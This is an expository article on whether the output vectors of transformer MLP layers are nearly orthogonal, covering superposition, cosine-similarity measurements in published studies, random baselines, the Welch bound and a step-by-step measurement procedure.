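# Near-orthogonality of MLP output vectors in language models, and what it says about superposition

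## What are MLP output vectors, and what is superposition?

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind most current text-generating AI, contain multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds some multiple of a fixed vector, its output vector, to the model's running state. A layer usually has several times more output vectors than the state has dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another, but in trained models most pairs are nearly perpendicular. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have taken this as a sign of superposition, the idea that a model stores more separate pieces of information than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

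### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The vector's number of dimensions is the model's width, d, which ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

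Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, process each position separately and hold most of the model's parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports about 8d² parameters in an MLP layer and about 4d² in an attention layer.

An MLP layer with n neurons takes the residual stream vector x (usually after a rescaling step, layer normalization) and computes its dot product with n input weight vectors k₁, …, kₙ, the rows of a matrix W_in. It passes each result, plus a constant, through an activation function f. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This gives every neuron a single number, its activation:

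aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The output projection W_out, a matrix with d rows and n columns, then turns the n activations back into a vector of length d. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers is the same thing as adding up its columns with those numbers as weights, so

MLP(x) = W_out a + b_out = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b_out

where wᵢ is column i of W_out. That column is the neuron's output vector. Training fixes it, and from then on the text changes only the activation in front of it. Whatever the input, neuron i can push the residual stream along one line and no other.

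The smallest GPT-2 model has d = 768 and n = 3,072, which gives 36,864 output vectors across its 12 layers. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the sum above usually has hundreds of non-zero terms. Some of the individual terms are easy to interpret. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied output vectors by the unembedding to see which tokens each one promotes. For one GPT-2 vector, "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" ranked near the top.

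A layer small enough to draw makes the crowding visible. Let d = 2 and n = 3, with ReLU and no constants. The input weight vectors are k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0, 1) and k₃ = (1, −1), and the output vectors are w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1). If the residual stream holds x = (3, 1), the dot products are 3, 1 and 2. All are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone, and the layer adds

3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (8, 3)

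which moves the residual stream to (11, 4). Three arrows now share a plane. The arrows w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, which uses up the plane, and w₃ has to lean towards at least one of them. There is a price for this. Activations of 4, 3 and 0 would also have produced (8, 3), so nobody could tell from the sum alone whether the third neuron was active. Every layer with more neurons than dimensions has the same ambiguity. How much it matters depends on which combinations of activations actually occur.

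### Gated layers

Many newer models use a gated MLP, a design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. The version with the name SwiGLU gives each neuron two input weight vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and a linear input vector uᵢ, and multiplies what they produce:

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Engineers usually call the three weight matrices the gate, up and down projections, as does *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). The down projection is W_out. The MLP then computes the same sum as before from the activations, so the output vectors play the same role.

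A third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer kept the total constant by cutting the hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 at a width of 768. That leaves about 2.7 output vectors per dimension instead of four, which is still too many for all of them to be perpendicular.

A ReLU activation is never negative, so a ReLU neuron can only add its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can subtract its output vector, because its activation can be strongly negative. They also note that reversing the signs of both uᵢ and wᵢ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of the cosine similarity between two output vectors in a gated layer is therefore arbitrary, and only its magnitude matters.

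### Rows, columns and cosines

Checking these claims on a real model requires knowing whether its code stores the output vectors as rows or columns of W_out. PyTorch's *Linear* layer stores its weights with outputs first, so W_out has shape d by n and the output vectors are columns, as above. The GPT-2 code in the Transformers library instead uses Conv1D, which works like a linear layer with the weights transposed, according to Hugging Face's *カスタムレイヤーとユーティリティ* ("custom layers and utilities"), so the output vectors are rows. They are also rows in *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the main class of the interpretability library TransformerLens. Papers differ too. The 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues writes the output vectors as rows of an n-by-d matrix, while *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) writes them as columns.

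Each output vector must have d entries, so its length shows whether it was taken along the right axis of the weight matrix. For GPT-2, the right axis gives 3,072 vectors of length 768, while the wrong one gives 768 vectors of length 3,072. Picking the wrong axis raises no error message, but it removes what makes the question interesting, which is that there are more vectors than dimensions. A space of 3,072 dimensions has room for 768 exactly perpendicular vectors.

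When TransformerLens loads a model, by default it subtracts from each output vector the average of that vector's entries. If the model uses layer normalization, this doesn't affect what the model computes, because layer normalization removes the average anyway. But it does change the vectors, and therefore the angles between them. The library also has a loading function that skips this processing.

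The usual measure of those angles is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors. In the small example, w₁ and w₂ have cosine 0, while w₁ and w₃ have cosine 2 / (2 × √2), or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The formula divides out the vectors' lengths, so the cosine doesn't measure how strong either neuron's effect is.

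Two vectors are nearly orthogonal if the absolute value of their cosine is at most some small number ε. *JoMA* (2023), a theoretical study of how transformers learn, uses a condition of this form for token embeddings. There is no standard value of ε. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, which is close to perpendicular, but a move of one unit along the first vector is still a move of a tenth of a unit along the second. For a set of vectors, the definition must also specify whether every pair has to meet the limit or only the average, because a set with a low average can still contain a few almost parallel pairs.

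### Features and superposition

Superposition concerns features, which are harder to pin down than the weights discussed so far, since anyone with a copy of the model can inspect its weights. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes a feature as a property of the input, normally one that the model represents, and admits that the idea is fuzzy. For example, a feature might be that the text is Python code, or that the current token is the last one in "Eiffel Tower". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, though they did not insist on it. Under that definition, a feature is roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network.

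Most of this work also assumes that each feature has a direction in the network's activation space. The network's state is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This sum is a hypothesis about what a trained network has learned. The MLP equation has the same form, a sum of fixed vectors with varying coefficients, but it holds even for a network with random weights, so the shared form doesn't show that output vectors are feature directions.

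A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. For example, being Python code is a sparse feature of text in general. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, annotators looked at the 25 inputs that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons and identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. This suggests polysemanticity but does not measure it, because the annotators did not have to judge whether a neuron's patterns were unrelated.

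In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. If a later layer reads one feature by projecting onto its direction, it also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. This error is called interference. It is lower when features are sparse, because few of them are active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that could represent five sparse features in two dimensions.

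Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* illustrates the difference with a network of four ReLU neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first. Its neurons respond to both x and y, so they look polysemantic, but the network doesn't need superposition because it has four neurons and only two quantities to represent.

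### More features than dimensions, or more features than neurons?

The word "superposition" covers two claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. In what Nanda calls bottleneck superposition, a model represents more than d features in its residual stream, which has d dimensions. In what he calls neuron superposition, it represents more than n features in the activations of a single MLP layer, which has n neurons.

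Suppose a GPT-2 layer with 3,072 neurons computes 2,000 features, each with its own neuron. There is no neuron superposition. But if the layer writes each feature to the residual stream along its own direction, the 2,000 features must share 768 dimensions, so there is bottleneck superposition. The layer would have to compute more than 3,072 features to have both kinds.

Nanda finds bottleneck superposition unsurprising, because a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens has to fit into 768 dimensions before the model has computed anything. This argument counts every token as a separate feature. The mismatch grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one. Neuron superposition is a stronger claim, because the network would have to compute on more features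 than it has activation functions.

Solving the problem for neurons would not solve it in the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer with a width of 256. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers attribute such connections to the compression of many interactions into few dimensions.

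Output vectors lie in the residual stream, so the angles between them can give direct evidence only about bottleneck superposition. In activation space, each neuron has its own axis, and these axes are exactly perpendicular in every network, trained or not.

The argument from near-orthogonality to superposition is that an MLP layer has more output vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, and in trained models these vectors barely overlap, so the model stores more features than it has dimensions. Engineers choose the number of vectors before training, so the surplus alone is not evidence of anything learned. The evidence has to come from the small overlap, which counts only if chance would not have produced it anyway. The argument also assumes that different output vectors represent different features, a premise people tend to leave unstated.

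## How is near-orthogonality measured, and what has been found in trained models?

The main published measurement of the angles between output vectors is in an appendix to *JoMA*, which checks an assumption of the paper's own theory. The main part of that theory takes the embeddings of different tokens to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two have a dot product of zero. If the residual stream holds a weighted sum of such embeddings, its dot product with one token's embedding is exactly that token's weight. This makes it possible to work out how a neuron learns to respond to each token separately. *JoMA* justifies the assumption by supposing that the width is large enough, but the assumption can't hold exactly for a real vocabulary, which has far more tokens than the model has dimensions.

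They measured the columns of each MLP layer's output projection, one for each neuron, rather than token embeddings, although the appendix has the heading "Orthogonality of embedding vectors". The appendix does not explain this choice. A likely reason is that in a model with several layers, a neuron can represent a combination of tokens, and later layers then receive its output vector in place of an embedding.

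### Averages over all pairs

For two output vectors x₁ and x₂, the researchers computed

|x₁ · x₂| / (|x₁| |x₂|)

which is the cosine similarity without its sign, so opposite vectors count as overlapping completely. They then averaged it over all pairs of neurons in a layer. Each of n vectors has n − 1 possible partners, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With n = 4d that becomes 4d(4d − 1)/2, or 2d(4d − 1), the count in the appendix. A layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 4,717,056 pairs. LLaMA-2-7B, one of the models in the study, has gated layers with 11,008 neurons at a width of 4,096, so the general formula applies there and gives about 60.6 million.

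Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers saved copies of the weights, or checkpoints, throughout training. There are checkpoints for step 0, before any learning, for steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and for every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. *JoMA* plots the average for Pythia models of several sizes, first over all of training and then over the early steps alone. Only the final weights were available for the other four models, which were the language models BERT-Base, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B and the image model ViT-Huge.

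They concluded that the vectors are "almost orthogonal" throughout training, with cosines far below 1. This result is hard to interpret because the text of the appendix doesn't state the averages or describe a comparison with random vectors. Independent random vectors at width 768 average about 0.03, so an average of 0.1 would mean that the neurons overlap more than expected by chance, and 0.01 would mean that they overlap less, though both values are far below 1.

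The step-0 checkpoints partly make up for this. A new model's weights are random, so the vectors measured at step 0 are random too. If the vectors are almost orthogonal throughout training, including at step 0, then training did not first make the overlaps small.

An average can also be low when some pairs overlap completely. For example, a layer the size of GPT-2's could have 3,072 output vectors made up of four identical copies of each of 768 perpendicular directions. Each vector has three exact duplicates and is perpendicular to the other 3,068, so the mean absolute cosine is 3/3,071, or about 0.001, far below the value for random vectors. Yet the layer writes in only 768 directions, as many as there are dimensions, so superposition isn't needed to explain it. A low average therefore doesn't establish that a layer has more distinct directions than dimensions. Ruling out this kind of duplication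 requires finding each neuron's closest neighbour.

### Closest neighbours

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for Pythia-160M and for small and medium replications of GPT-2. They were mainly interested in "universal" neurons, which are active on the same text in copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. Among these they noticed many apparent duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. This puzzled them, because one neuron with twice the output weight could replace two identical ones.

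Gurnee and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the most similar other neuron for each neuron, once by input weights and once by output weights, and plotted the distribution of these highest values. Very few neurons were literal duplicates. Universal neurons had much closer neighbours than the rest, and the small GPT-2 model had more redundancy than the other two models. Gurnee and colleagues think the apparent duplicates may respond to the same common feature but differ in which rarer features they also respond to. Another possibility they favour is that each neuron computes the same feature with its own errors, which partly cancel when the model adds the outputs together.

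Wholesale copying therefore does not occur in these three models, but its absence is a weaker property than near-orthogonality. If a neuron's closest neighbour has a cosine of 0.5 with it, the two are far from duplicates, but the angle between their output vectors is only 60 degrees.

The size of the set matters as well, because the more vectors there are, the closer the nearest one tends to be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the average of these highest values as their measure of superposition in artificial data:

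ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ max |dᵢ · dⱼ|, where the maximum is over all j other than i

Here the dᵢ are N unit vectors, and the paper's standard data set has 16,384 of them in 768 dimensions. Even after a short optimization pushes the initially random vectors apart, ρ is about 0.15, roughly five times the average absolute cosine of random pairs in 768 dimensions. A closest-neighbour cosine of 0.15 in a trained model would therefore not be evidence that training had drawn two neurons' output vectors together. The fair comparison is with a random set of the same size and width.

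### An opposite pair in neighbouring layers

The most striking pair of neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study is neuron 945 in layer 23 and neuron 2,882 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium. Their output vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.886, or an angle of about 152 degrees.

The researchers found the pair while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. Neuron 945 has the 15th-largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on which next token the model prefers. When they fixed its activation at high values, the final layer normalization divided the residual stream by a larger number. This shrank the differences between the token scores and made the model less certain. The opposite neuron in layer 22 made the model more certain. In the small GPT-2 model, they found a pair that was even closer to opposite.

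A model may have such pairs because it takes two neurons to push the residual stream strongly in both directions along a line. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, never goes far below zero, so a neuron can add a large multiple of its output vector but can subtract only a small one.

Several common measurements would miss this pair. It barely affects an average over billions of pairs, and a search for the highest signed cosine would skip it because its cosine is −0.886. A comparison within single layers, like the one in *JoMA*, would also exclude it because its two neurons are in different layers. In the smallest GPT-2, only about one pair of neurons in twelve lies within a single layer. Pairs that span layers matter too, because all layers write to the same residual stream and later layers read what has accumulated there.

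*DOCS* (2025) measures how similar the weights of two layers in a language model are. For each column of one layer's matrix, it finds the largest absolute cosine with any column of the other layer's matrix. It repeats this in the other direction, then fits a statistical distribution to these maxima to get one score for the two layers. In the down projections of Gemma-2-27B, neighbouring layers scored higher than distant ones, though the first and last layers were also somewhat similar. If the matrices follow PyTorch's layout, their columns are the output vectors, and the result means that nearby layers write in more similar directions than distant layers do.

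### Two Gram matrices

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) plots the overlaps between vectors in the smallest GPT-2 instead of reducing the cosines to a number. Vector symbolic architectures are methods that compute with symbols represented as long, nearly orthogonal vectors, and the researchers wanted to know whether GPT-2's weights would suit such a scheme. For the token embeddings, the attention matrices and the MLP output projections, they computed the Gram matrix MᵀM, a table of the dot products between all pairs of columns of M. When the columns are the MLP output vectors, the table has one row and one column for each neuron. Its diagonal holds each vector's squared length, and the other entries show how much different vectors overlap.

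In every case they saw "strong diagonals with minimal artifacts", which they took as a sign of near-orthogonality. For the MLPs they show excerpts of the tables for layers 0 and 5, without numbers or a random baseline. Random vectors also produce a strong diagonal. An excerpt covering 100 neurons would include 4,950 pairs, about a thousandth of those in the layer, so it would probably miss rare overlaps. The excerpts are good evidence that typical pairs in these two layers don't overlap much, but weak evidence about the exceptions.

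A matrix of weights has a second Gram matrix, and the two are easy to confuse. The small layer from the previous section had output vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the columns of a matrix W_out with two rows and three columns. Its two Gram matrices are:

| Product | Compares | Rows of the result |
|---|---|---|
| W_outᵀ W_out | neurons with neurons | (4, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1), (2, 1, 2) |
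| W_out W_outᵀ | dimensions with dimensions | (5, 1), (1, 2) |

Only the neuron-by-neuron table contains the overlaps between output vectors. The dimension-by-dimension table, with d rows and d columns, measures how evenly the output vectors together cover the space. If it is a multiple of the identity matrix (equal numbers on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the vectors cover all directions equally, but some can still point in the same direction. In the imaginary layer with four copies of each perpendicular direction, all of length one, this table is exactly four times the identity, although every output vector has three duplicates.

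*CoreMatching* (2025), a method for speeding up models that process images and text, shows why the size of the table matters. Its theoretical argument requires the down projection W_d to satisfy W_d W_dᵀ ≈ λI, where I is the identity and λ a constant. The paper supports this with pictures from the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It uses the condition to prove that the MLP's output projection preserves angles, so the cosine between two tokens' outputs is the same as the cosine between their activations.

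The proof requires a neuron-by-neuron table because it multiplies lists of activations. But such a table cannot be a multiple of the identity when there are more neurons than dimensions, because all the output vectors would have to be perpendicular. Nor can the layer preserve every angle between lists of activations. In the small layer, the activations (3, 1, 2) and (4, 3, 0) have a cosine of about 0.80, but both produce the output (8, 3), so their outputs have a cosine of 1. *CoreMatching* gives the shape of W_d as N by 4N, where N is the width, so W_d W_dᵀ is a dimension-by-dimension table. That table can be close to a multiple of the identity, but this would not show that the neurons' output vectors are nearly orthogonal.

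### Signs and shared directions

Taking absolute values discards the difference between a set in which positive and negative cosines balance and one in which nearly all are positive. The signed average brings it back, and it has a simple meaning. Scale n vectors to length one and let m be their average. The squared length of their sum, n²|m|², equals n (each vector's dot product with itself) plus the cosines of all ordered pairs. The mean signed cosine is therefore

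(n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1)

which for large n is nearly |m|², the squared length of the average vector. A clearly positive value means that the vectors have a component in common. A value near zero means that they have almost none, but individual cosines can still be large. If half of the vectors pointed one way and half the opposite way, the signed average would be close to zero while every absolute cosine was 1.

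This can matter a lot for token embeddings. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that cosines between input embeddings are mostly positive in almost all the models it covers, sometimes by a wide margin. For RoBERTa-large, with a width of 1,024, the mean cosine is 0.32 and the middle half of the values lies between 0.27 and 0.38. By the formula above, the average of its embeddings, once each is scaled to unit length, has a length of about 0.57. T5-large, with the same width, has a mean cosine of 0.12. Cosines near −1 seem to be "unheard of" among embeddings, which makes the opposite pair of GPT-2 neurons more striking.

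*Representational Capacity* (2026) measures cosine similarities between token embeddings in dozens of language models and finds two groups of models. In the first group, mostly wider models, the similarities cluster tightly around zero. In the second, mostly narrower models, the distributions are broad, with means typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all models in the second group use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but so do a few in the first, so this doesn't fully explain the split.

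A high mean cosine is weaker evidence against superposition in a model's embeddings than the researchers suggest when they call it the clearest evidence. A positive mean can come from a single shared direction, which takes up only one dimension, and the embeddings could still be nearly orthogonal in the remaining dimensions. If each RoBERTa-large embedding has the same share of its length along the common direction, removing that component would centre the cosines near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. That spread, unlike the mean, shows that these embeddings are not close to orthogonal even then, because it is about four times as wide as for random vectors.

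These results also limit how much *JoMA*'s measurement supports its theory. The theory's assumption is about token embeddings, which overlap substantially in many models even if the output vectors overlap only slightly.

In gated layers, the sign of each cosine is arbitrary, so the signed average has no fixed meaning. A full histogram of the cosines' absolute values is better than any single number because it shows both the typical overlap and the rare large overlaps.

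### The choice of coordinates

All these measures also depend on how the weights are adjusted before computing cosines. The most common adjustment, which TransformerLens makes by default, subtracts from each output vector the average of its entries. Gurnee and colleagues used it, but the GPT-2 study with the Gram matrix pictures turned it off, so the two papers measured slightly different output vectors for GPT-2.

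Subtracting each vector's average entry can change cosines drastically when there are only a few dimensions. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, but subtracting their average entry of 1 leaves (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which are opposite. With hundreds of dimensions the change is usually smaller, because the subtraction removes only one direction, the one in which all entries are equal. It still matters if many vectors have a large component in that direction. If that component is 0.3 of each vector's length, it adds 0.09 to the cosine between two vectors, which is a lot when typical cosines are a few hundredths.

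The adjustment makes sense only if the average doesn't affect later layers, as in a model with layer normalization. LLaMA-2 and many later models use RMS normalization, which divides the vector by a measure of its size without first subtracting the average. The average can affect later layers in those models, so it should be kept.

Stretching the coordinates unequally also changes angles. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first coordinate by 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying every coordinate by the same number, or each output vector by its own positive factor, doesn't change the angles, because the cosine divides out lengths.

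Transformers do stretch their coordinates unequally. After normalizing the residual stream, most models multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. If γ is the list of gains, x̂ the normalized vector and k a neuron's input weight vector, the neuron computes

k · (γ ⊙ x̂) = (γ ⊙ k) · x̂

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Both sides give the same number, so researchers often "fold" the gains into the weights, replacing k with γ ⊙ k and every gain with 1. The model behaves exactly as before, but the angles between input weight vectors have changed.

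Folding gains into the layers that read the residual stream does not change the output vectors, so their cosines in the raw weights describe overlap in the residual stream itself. To measure how much two neurons' outputs overlap for a particular later layer, one compares γ ⊙ w₁ and γ ⊙ w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the output vectors and γ is that layer's gains. Gains differ between layers, so the same two neurons can be almost perpendicular for one layer and overlap noticeably for another. Anyone who reports a cosine should therefore specify the coordinates. Raw coordinates are the usual choice and have the advantage of not depending on the choice of later layer.

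### Newer models

Published measurements of the angles between output vectors within a layer cover models from BERT (2018) to LLaMA-2 (2023). There appear to be none for models released in 2025 or 2026.

*DOCS* has the closest result for a somewhat newer model. It applies *JoMA*'s measure, the mean absolute cosine, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but to the query and output matrices of the attention layers rather than to the MLP output vectors. These matrices are square, with 4,096 columns of 4,096 entries each, so all their columns could in principle be exactly perpendicular, which is impossible for an MLP's output vectors.

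The researchers compared these matrices with artificial ones of the form I + θv1ᵀ, which are made by adding θ times the same random vector v to every column of the identity matrix. Most of the Llama matrices had a lower average than the artificial ones with θ = 0.003. The researchers concluded that these Llama matrices are highly orthogonal, because the artificial ones differ only very slightly from the identity.

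The disturbance adds the same vector, 0.003v, to every column. The entries of v come from a standard normal distribution, so the squared length of 0.003v is about 0.003² × 4,096, or 0.037, and any two columns have a cosine of roughly 0.036. Independent random vectors of the same dimension would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. A matrix could therefore pass this test even if its columns overlap almost three times as much as expected by chance.

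The original question is also more pressing for newer mixture-of-experts models, which can have many more output vectors per dimension. Each MLP layer in these models consists of several parallel MLPs, called experts, each with its own output projection, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer with 14,336 neurons each, so each layer has 114,688 output vectors in 4,096 dimensions, or 28 per dimension compared with GPT-2's four. Comparing vectors only within one expert would leave out most of the pairs.

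### A short procedure

Anyone with a model's weights can make the measurement. For one MLP layer, the steps are:

1. Load the weights without automatic processing and take the output vectors from W_out. Check that there are n of them and that each has d entries.
2. Subtract each vector's average entry only if the model's normalization removes it. Record the choice, and ideally compute the results both ways.
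3. Divide every vector by its length. Set aside any vector of length zero, since it has no direction.
4. Multiply the vectors to get the neuron-by-neuron Gram matrix. It should have n rows and n columns, with ones on the diagonal. If it is too large for the computer's memory, compute it in blocks of rows, as the *SynthSAEBench* software does.
5. From the entries above the diagonal, compute the mean absolute cosine and plot a histogram of the absolute values. For layers without gates, compute the signed mean too.
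6. For each neuron, find the largest absolute cosine with any other neuron, and look at the most extreme pairs individually.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for pairs of neurons in different layers, or in different experts.
8. Run the same code on random vectors of the same number and width and, if the developers released one, on the checkpoint from before training.

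## Are trained output vectors any more orthogonal than random ones?

Trained output vectors are probably no more orthogonal than random ones. In the most direct published comparison for a language model's MLP layers, they overlap slightly more. How much this matters depends on how much random vectors overlap, and on how far below that level the overlap in any crowded set of vectors could fall.

### What chance alone gives

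The cosine between two vectors with independent, uniformly random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d, for any d. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between the vectors, so we can rotate it until the second vector lies along the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. Each value of this coordinate is as likely as its negative, so its mean is 0. Its variance is therefore the average of its square, which is 1/d because the squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average.

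The root mean square of the cosine, the square root of its average square, is then 1/√d. In hundreds of dimensions the distribution is very close to a normal distribution, which is the form given in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. So

mean |cos| ≈ √(2/(πd))

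| Width d | Root mean square | Mean absolute cosine | 95% of pairs are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.061 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.031 |

The formula doesn't include the number of vectors, so adding more random vectors leaves the average unchanged, although it brings the closest pair closer together. At the width of the smallest GPT-2, the mean absolute cosine is about 0.029 for both 3,072 random vectors and 3 million.

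An untrained model matches this baseline. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) describes the standard GPT-2 initialization, which draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and applies an extra scaling factor to the matrices that write to the residual stream. Vectors drawn this way point in uniformly random directions, and the scaling doesn't change the cosines between them. The step-0 Pythia checkpoints in *JoMA* are samples of the same kind. Near-orthogonality is therefore present before training, which can preserve, strengthen or weaken it.

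Random output vectors are useful even before training. ReLU activations are never negative, so their average is above zero in every layer. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) shows that in a simplified network with only one weight matrix per layer, these averages add up along a single direction as depth increases. A second random matrix, the output projection, prevents this by sending each layer's average in an unrelated direction.

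Average angles are even less informative than average absolute cosines. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its theory that the vectors representing different facts are orthogonal. To check this, they extracted such vectors from MLP layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 3,000 facts and found average angles near 90 degrees. But the angles between random vectors average 90 degrees at every width, even in two dimensions, because angles above and below 90 degrees cancel.

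### How far below chance a layer could get

When a layer has more output vectors than dimensions, the cosines between them can't all be zero, and their average square has an exact lower limit. If the n output vectors are scaled to length one and used as the columns of a d × n matrix U, the neuron-by-neuron Gram matrix G = UᵀU contains all the cosines. Its eigenvalues measure how the vectors' total squared length is divided among a set of perpendicular directions.

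1. The diagonal of G consists of n ones, so the eigenvalues add up to n.
2. The vectors have only d dimensions to occupy, so at most d eigenvalues are above zero.
3. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If d numbers have a fixed sum n, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to n/d, and it is then n²/d.
4. The diagonal accounts for n of this total. The rest comes from the n(n − 1) cosines between different vectors.

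This gives

mean cos² ≥ (n²/d − n) / (n(n − 1)) = (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

This limit is the Welch bound. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses it as a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine in a set. This follows because the largest value can't be smaller than the root mean square.

The small layer from the first section has output vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The cosines between them are 0, 0.71 and 0.71, so their mean squared cosine is 1/3. The lower bound for three vectors in two dimensions is 1/4, which vectors 120 degrees apart achieve. For random vectors in a plane, the mean squared cosine averages 1/2.

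With n = 4d, the bound is 3/(4d − 1), so the root mean square can't fall below about 0.87/√d. For random vectors it is 1/√d, only slightly more. For LLaMA-2-7B, with 11,008 neurons at a width of 4,096, the lowest possible value is 0.0124 and the random value is 0.0156. For a whole mixture-of-experts layer of Mixtral-8x7B, with 28 output vectors per dimension, the two values are 0.0153 and 0.0156.

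For n vectors in d dimensions, the lowest possible root mean square cosine similarity is about √(1 − d/n) times the random value. The more vectors a layer has per dimension, the less training can improve on random vectors, at least by this measure.

### Duplicates have the lowest average

The mean absolute cosine can fall much further without the layer making good use of its space. In the imaginary layer with four copies of each of d perpendicular directions, every cosine is 0 or 1, so the mean absolute cosine and the mean squared cosine both equal 3/(4d − 1), which is exactly the Welch bound. At d = 512 that is 0.0015, 24 times lower than the 0.035 for random vectors, even though the layer has only d distinct directions.

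For a given number of vectors, the lowest possible mean absolute cosine always comes from a set of perpendicular directions with exact duplicates or opposites. An absolute cosine lies between 0 and 1, so it is never smaller than its square, and its mean can't fall below the Welch bound on the mean squared cosine. The mean reaches that bound only if every cosine is exactly 0, 1 or −1.

The other extreme is an equiangular tight frame, a set in which every pair of vectors has the same absolute cosine and the mean squared cosine is at the bound. Its largest overlap is the smallest possible for that n and d. Such sets exist only for some combinations of n and d, and never for more than d(d + 1)/2 vectors. The last row of the table below shows the values one would have if it existed at this size.

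| 2,048 vectors in 512 dimensions | Mean absolute cosine | Root mean square | Variance of squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of each direction | 0.0015 | 0.038 | 0.0015 |
| Random directions | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.000008 |
| All overlaps equal | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0 |

Mean absolute cosine makes the most redundant set look the most orthogonal and the most evenly spread set look the least. The root mean square cosine is the same for both. The variance of the squared cosines differs between them, because it is large for sets with duplicate vectors, small for random vectors and zero when all overlaps are equal in size.

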